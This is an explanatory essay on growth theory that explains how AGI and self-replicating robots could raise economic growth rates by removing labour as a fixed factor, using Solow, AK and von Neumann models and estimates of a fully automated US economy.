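# Why growth rates could rise after AGI: accelerating technology and the removal of fixed factors

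## Growth rates, factors of production and diminishing returns

Economic growth is the rise over time in the amount of goods and services an economy produces. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, reports that the US economy has grown at a steady rate of roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as skilled people, might end that stability. Combined with capable robots, it could also do physical work, and then machines that factories can build would do nearly all the work in the economy. Some economists expect the growth rate to rise as a result, which is a stronger prediction than a one-time gain in income.

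*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post on Jones's article, charts US income per person from 1870. Growth stayed close to 2 percent a year through electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, and Jones concludes that none of these inventions changed the long-run rate. Anyone who expects AGI to change it has to explain what would be different. The usual answer is that all the earlier machines still needed people to work with them, and people could not be manufactured. Stating that answer precisely requires some growth theory, most of it from the 1950s.

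### Output and its inputs

*Output*, written Y, is the quantity of goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. Its *growth rate*, g_Y, is the percentage by which it rises each year. An economy that makes 100 units this year and 102 next year has a g_Y of 2 percent.

Economists call the inputs to production factors. A *reproducible factor*, K, is one the economy can make more of with its own output, such as machines, robots or computer chips. A *fixed factor*, M, is one whose quantity does not rise with output. Land is the traditional example, and human labour is also fixed if population is constant, because a country that doubles its output can double its stock of trucks but does not get twice as many drivers.

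A *production function* is the rule that links inputs to output. The most common one in growth theory is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A × K^α × M^(1−α)

If α = 1/3 and 100 machines and 100 workers make 100 units, then 200 machines and 200 workers make 200 units. This property is called constant returns to scale. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey for readers outside economics, Trammell and Korinek (2020) justify it by imagining a second earth, which, with all its labour and capital, would presumably double output. But 200 machines with only 100 workers make 126 units, and 100 workers would need 800 machines to make 200. Economists call this pattern *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further machine adds less than the one before because it has fewer workers to go with it.

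The remaining letter, A, is the *technology level*, or how much output a given bundle of inputs yields. If the same 100 machines and 100 workers make 101 units next year, A has risen by 1 percent. Statisticians cannot observe A directly, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) divides an index of output by an index of combined capital and labour. The result captures new technology along with gains in efficiency, returns to scale and shifts of resources from one use to another. This measure rose by 0.9 percent a year in US private nonfarm business from 1987 to 2025.

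A *factor share* is the fraction of total income that goes to the owners of one input. In a competitive market, each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output. In the example, the hundredth machine adds about a third of a unit of output, so the owners of the 100 machines receive about 33 units and the workers receive the other 67. Under Cobb-Douglas, the shares always equal the exponents, α for capital and 1−α for labour, so economists can estimate α from income statistics. Capital's share in rich countries has historically been about a third.

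### How easily machines replace workers

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another, and Cobb-Douglas assumes it is exactly 1. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines. If σ is 0.5, firms use about 5 percent more machines per worker; if σ is 2, they use about 20 percent more. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Trammell and Korinek give bicycle frames and wheels as an example of perfect complements, with σ = 0, because extra wheels are useless without frames. Handmade and factory-made goods are close substitutes.

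The effect of adding machines to a workforce that doesn't grow depends on σ. In the table, the workforce is fixed at 100 and technology is constant. Each cell shows output, with capital's share of income in brackets.

| Machines | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 (33%) | 100 (33%) | 100 (33%) |
| 800 | 141 (6%) | 200 (33%) | 333 (80%) |
| 6,400 | 149 (0.8%) | 400 (33%) | 2,200 (97%) |

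If machines and workers are complements, output never passes 150 however many machines there are, and nearly all income goes to the scarce workers, whereas if they are perfect substitutes, output has no ceiling and nearly all income goes to the owners of machines. Today's economy is closer to the first case. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite recent estimates of σ for capital and labour between 0.3 and 0.7. Cobb-Douglas, which assumes σ = 1, therefore somewhat overstates how easily capital can replace labour today, but economists use it because its algebra is simple and its income shares stay constant. AGI matters in this framework because it could raise σ. A robot that does everything a worker does is a substitute for the worker, even if the estimates for earlier machines such as tractors and lathes are low.

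### The Solow model

In the standard account, an economy cannot grow indefinitely just by saving, even though machines make output and part of that output can become more machines. Robert Solow gave this account in 1956 in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, where he worked out what happens if a constant fraction of output goes into new capital. Trevor Swan published the same basic model that year (Dimand and Spencer 2009, *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model*), and many textbooks call it the Solow–Swan model.

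Solow let population grow, but here it stays constant to isolate the part of his model that matters for AGI. The earlier economy starts with 100 machines, 100 workers and 100 units of output. Each year, it invests 24 percent of its output and 6 percent of its machines wear out. Its technology does not change.

In the first year, the economy builds 24 machines and loses 6. The stock grows by 18 percent and output by almost 6 percent. By the time the economy has 400 machines, output is 159. It now builds 38 machines a year, but 24 wear out, and output is growing by only 1.2 percent. At 800 machines, output is 200 and the economy builds 48 machines a year, but 48 wear out, so growth stops.

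Saving more raises the level at which output settles but leaves its eventual growth rate at zero. If the economy doubles its investment rate to 48 percent, output rises to about 283 and stops there. (If machines never wore out, growth would never quite stop under Cobb-Douglas, but its rate would still fall towards zero.) In every version, growth fades because the workforce is fixed. Output rises more slowly than the stock of machines, and investment is a share of output, so each round of investment adds proportionally less to that stock.

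Now let technology improve at a steady rate g_A. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, and an exponent becomes a weight, so the Cobb-Douglas function turns into

g_Y = g_A + α × g_K

with no term for M, which does not grow. On a steady path capital must grow at the same rate as output. If it grew faster, the investment that output can supply would fall behind the stock it has to enlarge, and capital growth would slow; if it grew more slowly, the reverse would happen. Setting g_K equal to g_Y and solving gives

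g_Y = g_A / (1−α)

With α = 1/3 the multiplier, 1/(1−α), is 1.5. Technology that improves by 1.33 percent a year thus produces output growth of about 2 percent. The extra comes from a chain of reinvestment. A 1 percent gain in technology raises output by 1 percent at once. The higher output pays for 1 percent more capital, which raises output by another third of a percent, which pays for more capital again, and the series 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … adds up to 1.5. Technology starts the process and reproducible capital amplifies it. (Solow's text prints the long-run growth rate of output with one term missing. His own equations lead to the formula above once population growth is set to zero.)

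The formula fits American data reasonably well. For private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti give technology growth of 1.2 percent a year and an average labour share of 0.65, which implies growth of about 1.8 percent. The fit is looser for more recent Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. Technology growth of 0.9 percent a year since 1987 implies 1.4 percent with the same labour share, but output per hour grew by 2.0 percent. Adding the 0.5 percent a year that the agency attributes to changes in the makeup of the workforce, such as more education, closes most of the gap. Capital also grew faster than output over those decades, so the economy was not exactly on a steady path.

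Many economists instead treat technology as multiplying labour alone. Because labour has an exponent of 2/3 in the example, a 2 percent rise in the effectiveness of labour is equivalent to a 1.33 percent rise in A. Two reports of technology growth, one of 2 percent and one of 1.33 percent, may therefore describe the same economy.

### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Even at a constant growth rate, output rises by a larger absolute amount each year. At 2 percent a year, it doubles every 35 years and so rises eightfold in 105 years. AGI could change this in two ways. The growth rate could step up to a new constant level, such as 10 percent, at which output would double about every seven years. Or the rate could keep rising. Suppose it is 2 percent until output has doubled, 4 percent until output has doubled again, and 8 percent for the next doubling. The three doublings then take 35,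 18 and 9 years, so output rises eightfold in 62 years instead of 105. On a chart where equal vertical distances represent equal percentage changes, steady growth is a straight line, a step up makes the line steeper, and a rising rate makes it curve upwards.

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed that output per person grows at a roughly constant rate in the long run and that labour receives a roughly constant share of output. Growth theorists have since tried to explain both patterns. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a later and more technical version of their survey, uses these patterns, which AI might break, as its benchmark.

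It is surprising that both hold if machines and workers are complements. Machines have multiplied far faster than people, and the left-hand column of the table suggests that capital's share should have collapsed. Trammell and Korinek explain this by arguing that technology has mostly made labour more effective. Capital accumulates along with output but labour does not, so labour limits output, and inventors profit most from making it more effective. Effective labour then keeps pace with capital, and the shares stay stable.

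The US labour share fell to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). The series, which goes back to 1947, measures labour compensation against the value added by nonfarm businesses (Nordqvist, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, 2026). If 52.8 percent were the true exponent on labour, the Solow multiplier would be about 1.9 instead of 1.5. That inference is shaky because the labour share can also fall when firms gain more power over prices, which does not raise the multiplier.

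Steady growth is also fairly recent. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that growth in world output has sped up a great deal over the past 10,000 years, even though growth per person in the leading economies has been constant for the last 150. He explains this with the same distinction between factors. For most of history, more output meant more food and so more people, which made labour a reproducible factor. Once richer families began to have fewer children, more output no longer led to more people.

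### The two claims and what they need

AGI could affect both g_A and α in the formula g_Y = g_A / (1−α), so the thesis is best stated as two separate claims.

Removing fixed factors raises growth. If machines can do what workers do, work shifts from M to K, which raises the reproducible share α and therefore the multiplier. If α rose from 1/3 to 2/3, the multiplier would double to 3, and the same 1.33 percent technology growth would produce 4 percent output growth. If no fixed factors remained, α would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero. In that case, which economists call an AK economy, accumulation alone can keep output growing.

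If AI systems do research, the growth rate of technology, g_A, may rise, and output growth would rise with it. Doubling g_A to 2.67 percent while α stays at 1/3 also yields output growth of 4 percent.

The two effects multiply when they occur together. Doubling both the multiplier and the pace of technology takes growth from 2 percent to 8.

Either claim could be true without the other, but the case for the first is stronger. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production raises growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, whereas automating research alone might have only a moderate long-run effect. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, also attributes the much faster growth in his AGI scenarios to the end of labour scarcity, and warns that regulation, slow-moving organisations and chip shortages could delay it. Jones accepts that growth may accelerate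 but expects "weak links", tasks that remain hard to automate, to hold it back for a long time.

What the thesis needs can be set out as five premises:

1. Machines can do all the work that production requires, including physical work and the building of more machines. Any essential task that only people can do keeps human labour in the role of fixed factor.
2. Nothing else takes over that role. Solow was open about this: constant returns to capital and labour, he wrote, amounts to assuming "no scarce nonaugmentable resource like land". Once machines replace labour, land, energy, minerals and chips become the candidates. This premise carries the most weight, because one essential input in fixed supply is enough to bring diminishing returns back, and how severe they are depends on that input's share and on how easily others replace it.
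3. Machines can produce their own replacements and additions quickly. An economy without fixed factors still grows slowly if its robots and factories need decades to make a second set of themselves.
4. More research effort still buys faster technological progress, even as new ideas get harder to find.
5. Owners of capital go on investing a substantial part of what they earn, the output finds buyers, and the statistics that measure GDP register the increase.

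## Growth when every factor can be reproduced

Solow's economy stopped growing at 800 machines because it could add machines but not workers. Suppose engineers now develop a machine that does everything a worker does. Machines and workers become perfect substitutes, and output is the sum of what each group produces:

Y = AK + BL

Here L is the number of workers, B is what one worker produces in a year, and A is what one machine produces. Since machines are part of that output, Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build per year.

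The column for perfect substitutes in the earlier table has A = 1/3 and B = 2/3. As before, that economy has 100 workers, invests 24 percent of output and loses 6 percent of its machines each year. At 800 machines it makes 333 units of output, builds 80 machines and loses 48, so the stock is still growing by 4 percent a year. At 6,400 machines the stock grows by 2.25 percent. The rate keeps falling but never drops below 2 percent.

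To see where the 2 percent comes from, write s for the share of output that people save and invest, and δ for depreciation, the fraction of machines that wears out each year. The economy adds sY machines and loses δK. Dividing the difference by K gives the growth rate of capital:

g_K = s(A + BL/K) − δ

As machines multiply, workers' output per machine, BL/K, shrinks towards zero. Capital growth therefore approaches sA − δ, which is 0.24/3 − 0.06, or 2 percent. By then machines produce nearly all output, so Y is close to AK, which gives the AK economy its name. Each new machine adds as much output as the one before it, so diminishing returns have disappeared. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, even though each worker produces as much as ever.

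Doubling the investment rate to 48 percent raises long-run growth from 2 percent to 10 percent in the AK economy, whereas it left long-run growth at zero in Solow's economy.

None of this guarantees fast growth, or even any growth. With 24 percent of output invested and 6 percent depreciation, the economy keeps growing only if A exceeds 0.25. Below that level, investment would be too small to replace the machines that wear out, and the economy would settle into a steady state, much as in Solow's model. Growth therefore depends heavily on the measured size of A, which the next section covers.

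AK models are much older than the debate about AGI. In *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (1990; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1991), Rebelo notes that economists usually dismissed the simplest version because it seemed to leave out labour and land. Rebelo's answer was to count skills as a form of capital, since education can increase them. With AGI and capable robots, labour itself could be produced like other capital, so the model's assumption about labour would hold literally.

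### The level of technology sets the growth rate

In Solow's model, a one-time improvement in technology raises growth only temporarily. In an AK economy, it raises growth permanently, because the growth rate depends on A. Suppose people save 30 percent of output, 10 percent of machines wear out each year, and A is 0.5. Capital then grows at 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 5 percent a year. If a single invention raises A by a tenth, to 0.55, capital grows at 6.5 percent a year from then on, even if nobody invents anything again.

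Continuing improvement therefore means continuing acceleration. Let A rise by 3 percent a year. Since output is A times K, its growth rate is the sum of theirs:

g_Y = g_A + sA − δ

| Year | A | Capital growth | Output growth | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5% | 8% | 9 years |
| 23 | 1 | 20% | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 46 | 2 | 50% | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 69 | 4 | 110% | 113% | 11 months |

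Technology improves at a steady 3 percent a year, and people never save a larger share of their income. Growth speeds up only because each machine adds more to the stock of machines than it used to. Over the first 23 years, output rises more than twentyfold, compared with about sixfold if it grew at a constant 8 percent a year.

This pattern is double-exponential growth. Under ordinary exponential growth, the logarithm of the capital stock rises by the same amount every year. Here the yearly rise itself grows exponentially, apart from the constant subtraction for depreciation. Adding up the growth rates from year 0 to year t gives

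K(t) = K(0) × exp[ (sA(0)/g_A) × (e^(g_A t) − 1) − δt ]

with one exponential inside another. Depreciation explains why capital growth quadruples in the first 23 years although A only doubles. Gross additions to the stock go from 15 percent to 30, and subtracting 10 from each leaves 5 and 20. Later on this matters less, and the growth rate comes closer to doubling whenever A does.

Output in the formula stays finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth, in which output reaches infinity at a finite date, needs a stronger feedback, such as automated research that makes g_A itself rise. Even double-exponential growth could only be temporary, because there must be some physical limit to how fast factories can build factories.

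Steady technical progress makes growth accelerate only if it raises A, the output of a machine. Past progress has mostly made workers more effective. In the AK economy, that kind of progress raises B, which matters less and less as machines take over production, so improving B alone would not make growth accelerate.

Trammell and Korinek expect innovation to change direction, because once machines can substitute for scarce labour, inventors profit more from improving the machines. They also describe an economy in which ordinary technical progress raises the general technology level, A, without improving robots. Firms divide their capital between equipment and robots, and the robots do the same work as people. Output is Cobb-Douglas in equipment and work. Once robots are worth building, firms accumulate both kinds of capital, and any increase in A raises the output they produce together. Even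 the slow productivity growth of recent decades would be enough to make this economy's growth rate rise.

In that model, ordinary growth can trigger the switch to robots without a sudden breakthrough. Suppose a robot that replaces one worker costs $1 million and equipment has an exponent of 1/3. Firms start building robots when equipment per worker passes $500,000, because labour is then scarce enough, and wages high enough, to justify the price. Since ordinary growth keeps raising capital per worker, Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation should eventually become profitable if it is possible at any cost. Cheaper or better robots would make it profitable sooner.

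### How much of the economy has to be reproducible

A real economy contains thousands of kinds of machine, and most are useless without others, but returns to capital as a whole need not diminish if the economy can build more of every kind. Suppose output is the square root of robots times factories, so that 100 of each make 100 units. Doubling both doubles output, while doubling output with robots alone takes four times as many robots. An economy that can build both will keep them in proportion, and its total capital then behaves like the K in Y = AK. Rebelo shows the same for physical capital and skills. Each has diminishing returns by itself, but growth can continue for ever because the economy can expand the two together.

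An economy cannot keep growing by adding machines alone if it also needs an input that it cannot expand. Peretto and Seater (2007) explain why in *Factor-Eliminating Technical Change*. Under constant returns, output per machine depends only on the number of workers per machine. As machines multiply, workers per machine fall towards zero, and output per machine falls towards what a machine could make without workers. If labour is essential, that amount is zero, so a machine's output eventually no longer covers its replacement, and growth ends. If a machine can make something without workers, output per machine has a minimum above zero, and growth continues provided that the saved part of that minimum exceeds depreciation.

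The machine's unaided output need not be anywhere near what it makes with people. Jones and Manuelli (1990), in *A Convex Model of Equilibrium Growth*, keep a fixed factor in the production function and still obtain permanent growth. In their simplest case, output per worker is

f(k) = bk + g(k)

where k is capital per worker. The second term, g(k), is the extra output from combining machines with the fixed factor, and an additional machine adds less and less to it. The first term does not fade. Growth slows as the economy gets richer, but it slows towards a positive rate, as long as b is large enough to make further saving worthwhile. Solow had already considered this possibility in 1956.

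Any elasticity of substitution (σ) above 1 puts a floor under output per machine, but that floor can be too low to sustain growth. With the same 100 workers, 24 percent investment and 6 percent depreciation, and σ = 2, the floor is 1/9, well below the 0.25 that growth requires. The economy stops growing at 1,600 machines and 400 units of output, twice as much as under Cobb-Douglas. At these rates of saving and depreciation, σ would have to be almost 5 for accumulation alone to keep the economy growing.

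Technical progress makes this requirement easier to meet. If technology improves by 1.33 percent a year, the floor rises at the same rate and reaches 0.25 after about 61 years. From then on, machines can sustain their own growth even with σ = 2. For any elasticity above 1, progress that makes machines more productive eventually leads to the same acceleration as in the AK economy, though this may take a long time.

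Firms may also learn to do without the fixed factor. In Peretto and Seater's model, production is Cobb-Douglas, so labour is essential at first, but firms can pay for research that raises the exponent on capital. They start with labour alone and gradually learn to use machines. If people save enough, the exponent approaches 1, production approaches the AK form, and growth never ends. If they save too little, research stops being profitable while labour is still essential, and the economy stagnates as in Solow's model.

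### The core of capital goods

So far every good has come from the same production function, so a fixed factor that limits consumption also limits machine-building. The requirement for sustained growth is weaker if different industries use different inputs. Rebelo models an economy with two sectors. One makes machines using only machines, and the other makes consumption goods from machines and land with a Cobb-Douglas production function. Although land is essential to everything people consume, the economy grows without end, because the machine sector is an AK economy and its growing supply of machines keeps raising the output of the land.

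The amount of land affects the level of consumption but not its growth rate. Two countries with different natural resources would have different incomes but grow equally fast.

Rebelo then adds another type of capital good, which does require land, and growth continues as before. The general condition is that the economy has a "core" of capital goods that it can produce without the "direct or indirect contribution" of fixed factors. Including indirect contributions makes the condition demanding, because a single irreplaceable input early in the supply chain can exclude nearly everything downstream from the core. If chip factories could not operate without a limited group of human engineers, for example, chips would be outside the core, and so would every robot that contains a chip and every mine that depends on those robots. People can remain essential in restaurants and theatres, as long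 as their labour is not essential for making the machines used to produce other machines.

Trammell and Korinek apply the same structure to labour. Machines reproduce themselves without workers, while consumption goods need both machines and people. If production of consumption goods is Cobb-Douglas with an exponent of α on capital, then consumption grows at

g_C = α × g_K

With α = 1/3 and the capital growth rates from the table, consumption grows by 1.7 percent a year at first and by 6.7 percent after 23 years. It still accelerates, but far less than the stock of machines does. Workers still receive two-thirds of the income earned in making consumption goods.

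Machines also become cheaper in this economy. In Rebelo's version, their price relative to consumption goods falls at (1 − α) times the growth rate of capital, which is 3.3 percent a year at the start of the example. Total income, measured by the consumption it could buy, therefore grows only as fast as consumption, while the number of robots and factories grows much faster.

The result depends heavily on σ being exactly 1 in the consumption sector. If machines and workers are complements there, consumption is limited in the same way as output in the earlier table, and eventually grows only as fast as workers become more effective, however quickly the robots multiply. If they are substitutes, labour's share falls towards zero, as in the one-sector economy. Trammell and Korinek set aside the intermediate case, σ = 1, as only a technical possibility. It still shows that rapid growth and a stable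 labour share are logically compatible, and that self-replicating machines alone do not ensure rapid growth in consumption.

### How much people would save

The formula sA − δ treats the saving rate s as given, but people might save more or less than they do today if capital earned very high returns. Economists usually work this out by comparing what a household gains by waiting with how impatient it is. If the household gives up one unit of consumption to buy a machine, it earns A units over the next year and loses δ to wear, so its net return is A − δ. But it values consumption next year less than consumption now, by a rate of impatience ρ.

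What remains, A − ρ − δ, is the reward for waiting. As long as the reward is positive, the household shifts consumption towards the future. But the richer it expects to be next year, the less it values an extra unit then. The parameter η measures this dislike of uneven consumption. With η = 2, each 1 percent of extra consumption next year makes a further unit worth 2 percent less. The household stops shifting when this loss of value cancels the reward, and consumption then grows at

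g = (A − ρ − δ) / η

In the long run capital and output grow at the same rate, if A is constant.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses this rule in simulations of full automation. The simulated economy starts with machines doing about 61 percent of tasks and workers receiving two-thirds of income. In the reference scenario, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and output grows by about 2 percent a year. In two AGI scenarios, machines take over all the remaining tasks, within 20 years in one and within 5 in the other. These timelines follow an estimate that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.

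Both AGI scenarios end with output growing by 18 percent a year. A faster transition brings the acceleration forward without changing the final rate, which depends only on the parameters: A = 0.5, ρ = 0.04, δ = 0.1 and η = 2. Subtracting 0.14 from 0.5 and halving the result gives 0.18. Technology in the narrow sense plays no part, because A stays at 0.5 from beginning to end. The whole increase from 2 percent to 18 comes from removing labour as a fixed factor. (When Korinek and Suh put another fixed factor into the model, growth eventually stops.)

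Growth of 18 percent a year requires a high saving rate. For capital to grow that fast while 10 percent of it wears out each year, new investment must equal 28 percent of the stock. Since annual output is half the size of the stock, households must invest 56 percent of output. If they invested 25 percent instead, and nothing else changed, growth would be 2.5 percent, and full automation would barely show in the growth statistics.

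It makes some sense for the simulated households to save so much, because their net return is 40 percent a year, which turns one unit into 29 over ten years. But nobody has observed how a rich society behaves when everyone can earn 40 percent, so the saving rate is extrapolated from a formula.

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) uses the 18 percent growth rate as a benchmark, rather than an estimate, in a calculator of how poorer countries would fare after AGI. An economy that invests only 25 percent of its output could grow at the same rate if depreciation were 5 percent and A were 0.92. Latham-Proença sees no credible way to measure A for a capital stock that would include robots, data centres, power systems, mines and everything needed to reproduce them, and so tries rates between 10 and 30 percent.

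The value of η matters as much as that of A. The table varies both, holding A constant within each case, and keeps Korinek and Suh's other parameters.

| η | Growth, A = 0.5 | Share of output invested | Growth, A = 1 | Share of output invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 92% | 86% | 96% |
| 2 | 18% | 56% | 43% | 53% |
| 4 | 9% | 38% | 21.5% | 31.5% |

### Could lower saving stop the acceleration?

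When A doubles, households with η = 2 or η = 4 invest a smaller share of their output, since they can consume more and still have their capital grow faster. It might seem that growth would therefore slow as people get richer and gradually lose interest in saving.

With a constant η, the investment share falls too little to stop growth from accelerating. As A rises, the share approaches 1/η and goes no lower, so it tends to 50 percent when η is 2 and to 25 percent when η is 4. Multiplying a roughly constant share by a rising A still gives a rising growth rate. Trammell and Korinek prove that consumption grows double-exponentially if A grows at a steady rate and η is constant or stays below some upper limit. More impatient households do not change this, because ρ is fixed and A eventually becomes much larger than it.

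Growth stops accelerating only if η rises quickly and without limit as people become richer. To hold growth at 18 percent, η would have to rise from 2 to 4.8 when A reaches 1, and to 10.3 when A reaches 2. Jones and Manuelli give the example of exponential utility, in which η is proportional to consumption. Someone who consumes a hundred times as much is then a hundred times as averse to a given percentage difference in consumption between one year and the next. With a constant return on capital, people with these preferences raise their consumption by the same absolute amount each year, so consumption grows without bound but its growth rate falls toward zero. If A instead rises by 3 percent a year, those yearly increases also grow by 3 percent a year, and growth settles at 3 percent.

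These preferences are special but coherent, and evidence from today's incomes cannot rule out that people would have them at incomes a thousand times higher. But according to the theory, a society that saves somewhat less as it gets richer would still see its growth rate rise, so a more casual version of the objection fails.

Taxes can slow or end growth in ways that ordinary changes in taste cannot. A 30 percent tax on the net return to capital would reduce growth in the 18 percent economy to 12 percent, and a 90 percent tax would end growth. Jones and Manuelli derive both effects. In Solow's model, the same taxes would change the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Rebelo adds that a constant tax on consumption does not affect growth in the AK economy, because it falls equally on consumption now and later and so does not discourage saving. A constant tax rate on capital does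 not prevent acceleration if A keeps rising, because the after-tax return rises too.

### Who does the saving

These calculations treat everyone as a single household, but automation moves income between groups that may save at different rates. Trammell and Korinek point to evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital, which suggests that a shift towards capital income would raise saving. Models in which retired people own most of the capital suggest that the shift would lower saving, because retirees spend down their wealth.

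*Finite lifetimes and growth* (Jones and Manuelli, 1992) gives a stark version of the second possibility. Suppose people work when young, put their savings into capital, and sell all of it to pay for consumption when old. Each generation must then buy the entire capital stock out of its wages. In the economy Y = AK + BL, total wages are BL, which does not rise with the number of machines. The capital stock can never exceed total wages, so growth ends however productive the machines are. Jones and Manuelli find that redistributing income to the young can restart growth, even if an income tax funds it. Growth can also continue in economies with two sectors, for example if machine prices fall, as in Rebelo's model, so that the same wage buys more capital.

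The trap disappears if some owners never sell. They might leave their capital to their children, or hold it through firms that reinvest their profits. Mookherjee and Ray (2022), in *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, list conditions that are together sufficient for lasting growth: robots can replicate themselves, automation is technically possible in every sector, and a fraction of households have a minimum of patience or concern for their descendants. The other households need not save at all, because the capital that a patient minority keeps reinvesting compounds and in time makes up most of the economy.

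Reaching that stage is a separate problem because, during the transition, part of the money for new machines may come from wages that those machines will soon displace. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, use the term "automation breakaway" for the point when saving out of machine income alone can pay for both upkeep and further automation. In an AK economy with A = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, owners must spend 20 percent of their gross income on replacing worn-out machines, or invest 30 percent in total if capital is to grow by 5 percent a year. Once owners invest that much, maintaining or expanding capital at that rate no longer depends on workers' saving.

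Before breakaway, automation affects its own funding in two opposing ways. It can lower the wages from which workers save, a risk that Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff analysed in 2012, but it also raises machine owners' income. Edhan and Hellman show that the second effect can be strong enough to make further automation easier to finance even when it slightly lowers total output. They assume a fixed saving rate for each type of income, so their calculation does not cover the case where machine owners decide to spend the extra income instead of saving it.

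## How fast machines could reproduce themselves

Growth in an AK economy depends on how much a unit of capital produces in a year, and the examples so far have assumed a value for this. Measuring it is difficult because no machine builds copies of itself on its own. A robot factory needs steel, motors and electricity. The steel mill needs ore, machinery and electricity, and the power station needs steel. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to deal with such loops in a 1937 paper, which appeared in English in 1945 as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*.

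Von Neumann described an economy as a list of production methods. Each method turns certain quantities of goods into other goods over a fixed period, and all output goes back into production. Most proportions in which the economy could make its goods leave some idle while others run short. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which the economy can steadily expand, and reaching it requires a particular mix of industries.

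### An example with two goods

Suppose an economy contains only robots and machine tools, and neither wears out. Building one robot takes one robot and one machine tool working for a year. Building one machine tool takes four robots and one machine tool working for a year.

Let r be the number of robots per machine tool, and let both stocks grow at the rate g. For every machine tool it already has, the economy must then build g new tools and g × r new robots each year. That work occupies g(r + 4) robots and g(r + 1) tools. Only r robots and one tool are available, so growth faces two limits:

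g ≤ r / (r + 4) and g ≤ 1 / (r + 1)

As the number of robots per tool, r, increases, the first limit rises and the second falls. They are equal at r = 2, where g is one third. An economy with 600 robots and 300 tools can therefore build 200 robots and 100 tools in its first year and keep growing by 33 percent a year. Balanced growth is only 20 percent with one robot per tool, because robots are scarce, and 25 percent with three, because tools are scarce.

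If a tenth of both stocks wears out each year, the maximum growth rate falls from 33 to 23 percent. The lower figure corresponds to A − δ, the growth rate of an AK economy that saves all its output.

An economy that starts with the wrong mix should first build more of what it is short of, rather than expand everything evenly. With 600 robots and 600 machine tools, it does best to spend the first year building only robots. It ends the year with 1,200 robots and still 600 tools, which is the ideal mix, and from then on it grows by 33 percent a year. Economists call the general version of this the turnpike theorem, because a driver going a long way does best to get onto the fastest road first, even if that means a detour.

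Von Neumann treated labour as another input that the economy could expand. Workers enter his model through the food and other necessities they consume, and he assumed that their number could grow without limit. This treatment suits robots, though it describes people in rich countries poorly.

### The US economy without workers

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, applies von Neumann's method to American data in his series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The first part assumes that machines do all the work and that every industry otherwise keeps its present methods.

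The main data are the US input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, such as how many dollars' worth of steel go into a dollar's worth of cars. Other official statistics give the equipment and buildings that each industry holds and how fast they wear out. Binder adds public roads, water systems and power utilities, which private industry also relies on. This raises the capital stock, excluding land, from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

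The calculation then looks for the highest g at which the following can hold for every good at once:

output = inputs consumed in production + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital in use

At this stage, none of the output goes to households or exports. The two-good version took a few lines of algebra, and a computer solves the same kind of problem for 398 goods. The table gives the resulting annual growth rates, with each row adding a cost to the row above.

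| | Current use of plant | Emergency use | Round-the-clock use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Add the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Add costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Add construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Let people consume part of output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

These rates are continuously compounded, so at 0.59 output is 1.8 times as large after a year and doubles in 1.2 years. At 0.95 it doubles in about nine months. "Emergency use" means that plants run day and night, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance. In the last column they never stop, which no real factory could manage. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between these two cases.

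Replacing workers with robots costs little. Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and works almost continuously, doing the work of about four full-time employees. At $30 an hour, that work is worth about $260,000 a year, so the robot pays for itself in six weeks. Its control system runs in a data centre, where $425,000 of chips, buildings and power equipment replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing power matches a human brain.

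The third row doubles the capital that mines and wells require, as a rough allowance for poorer deposits and a switch away from fossil fuels. Delays lower growth somewhat more. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings between using the materials and starting production. Delays slow growth because the same materials could have gone into something that was already multiplying. At a growth rate of 0.6, an investment put to work at once would grow by a factor of e^(0.6 × 0.5), or 1.35, in the six months that materials sit in an unfinished building. A two-year wait for buildings would alone cut growth from 0.79 to 0.49.

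Consumption reduces growth more than any of the production costs. In the last row, Binder applies the saving rule from the previous section, which lengthens doubling times to 2.2 years at emergency use and 1.2 years at round-the-clock use.

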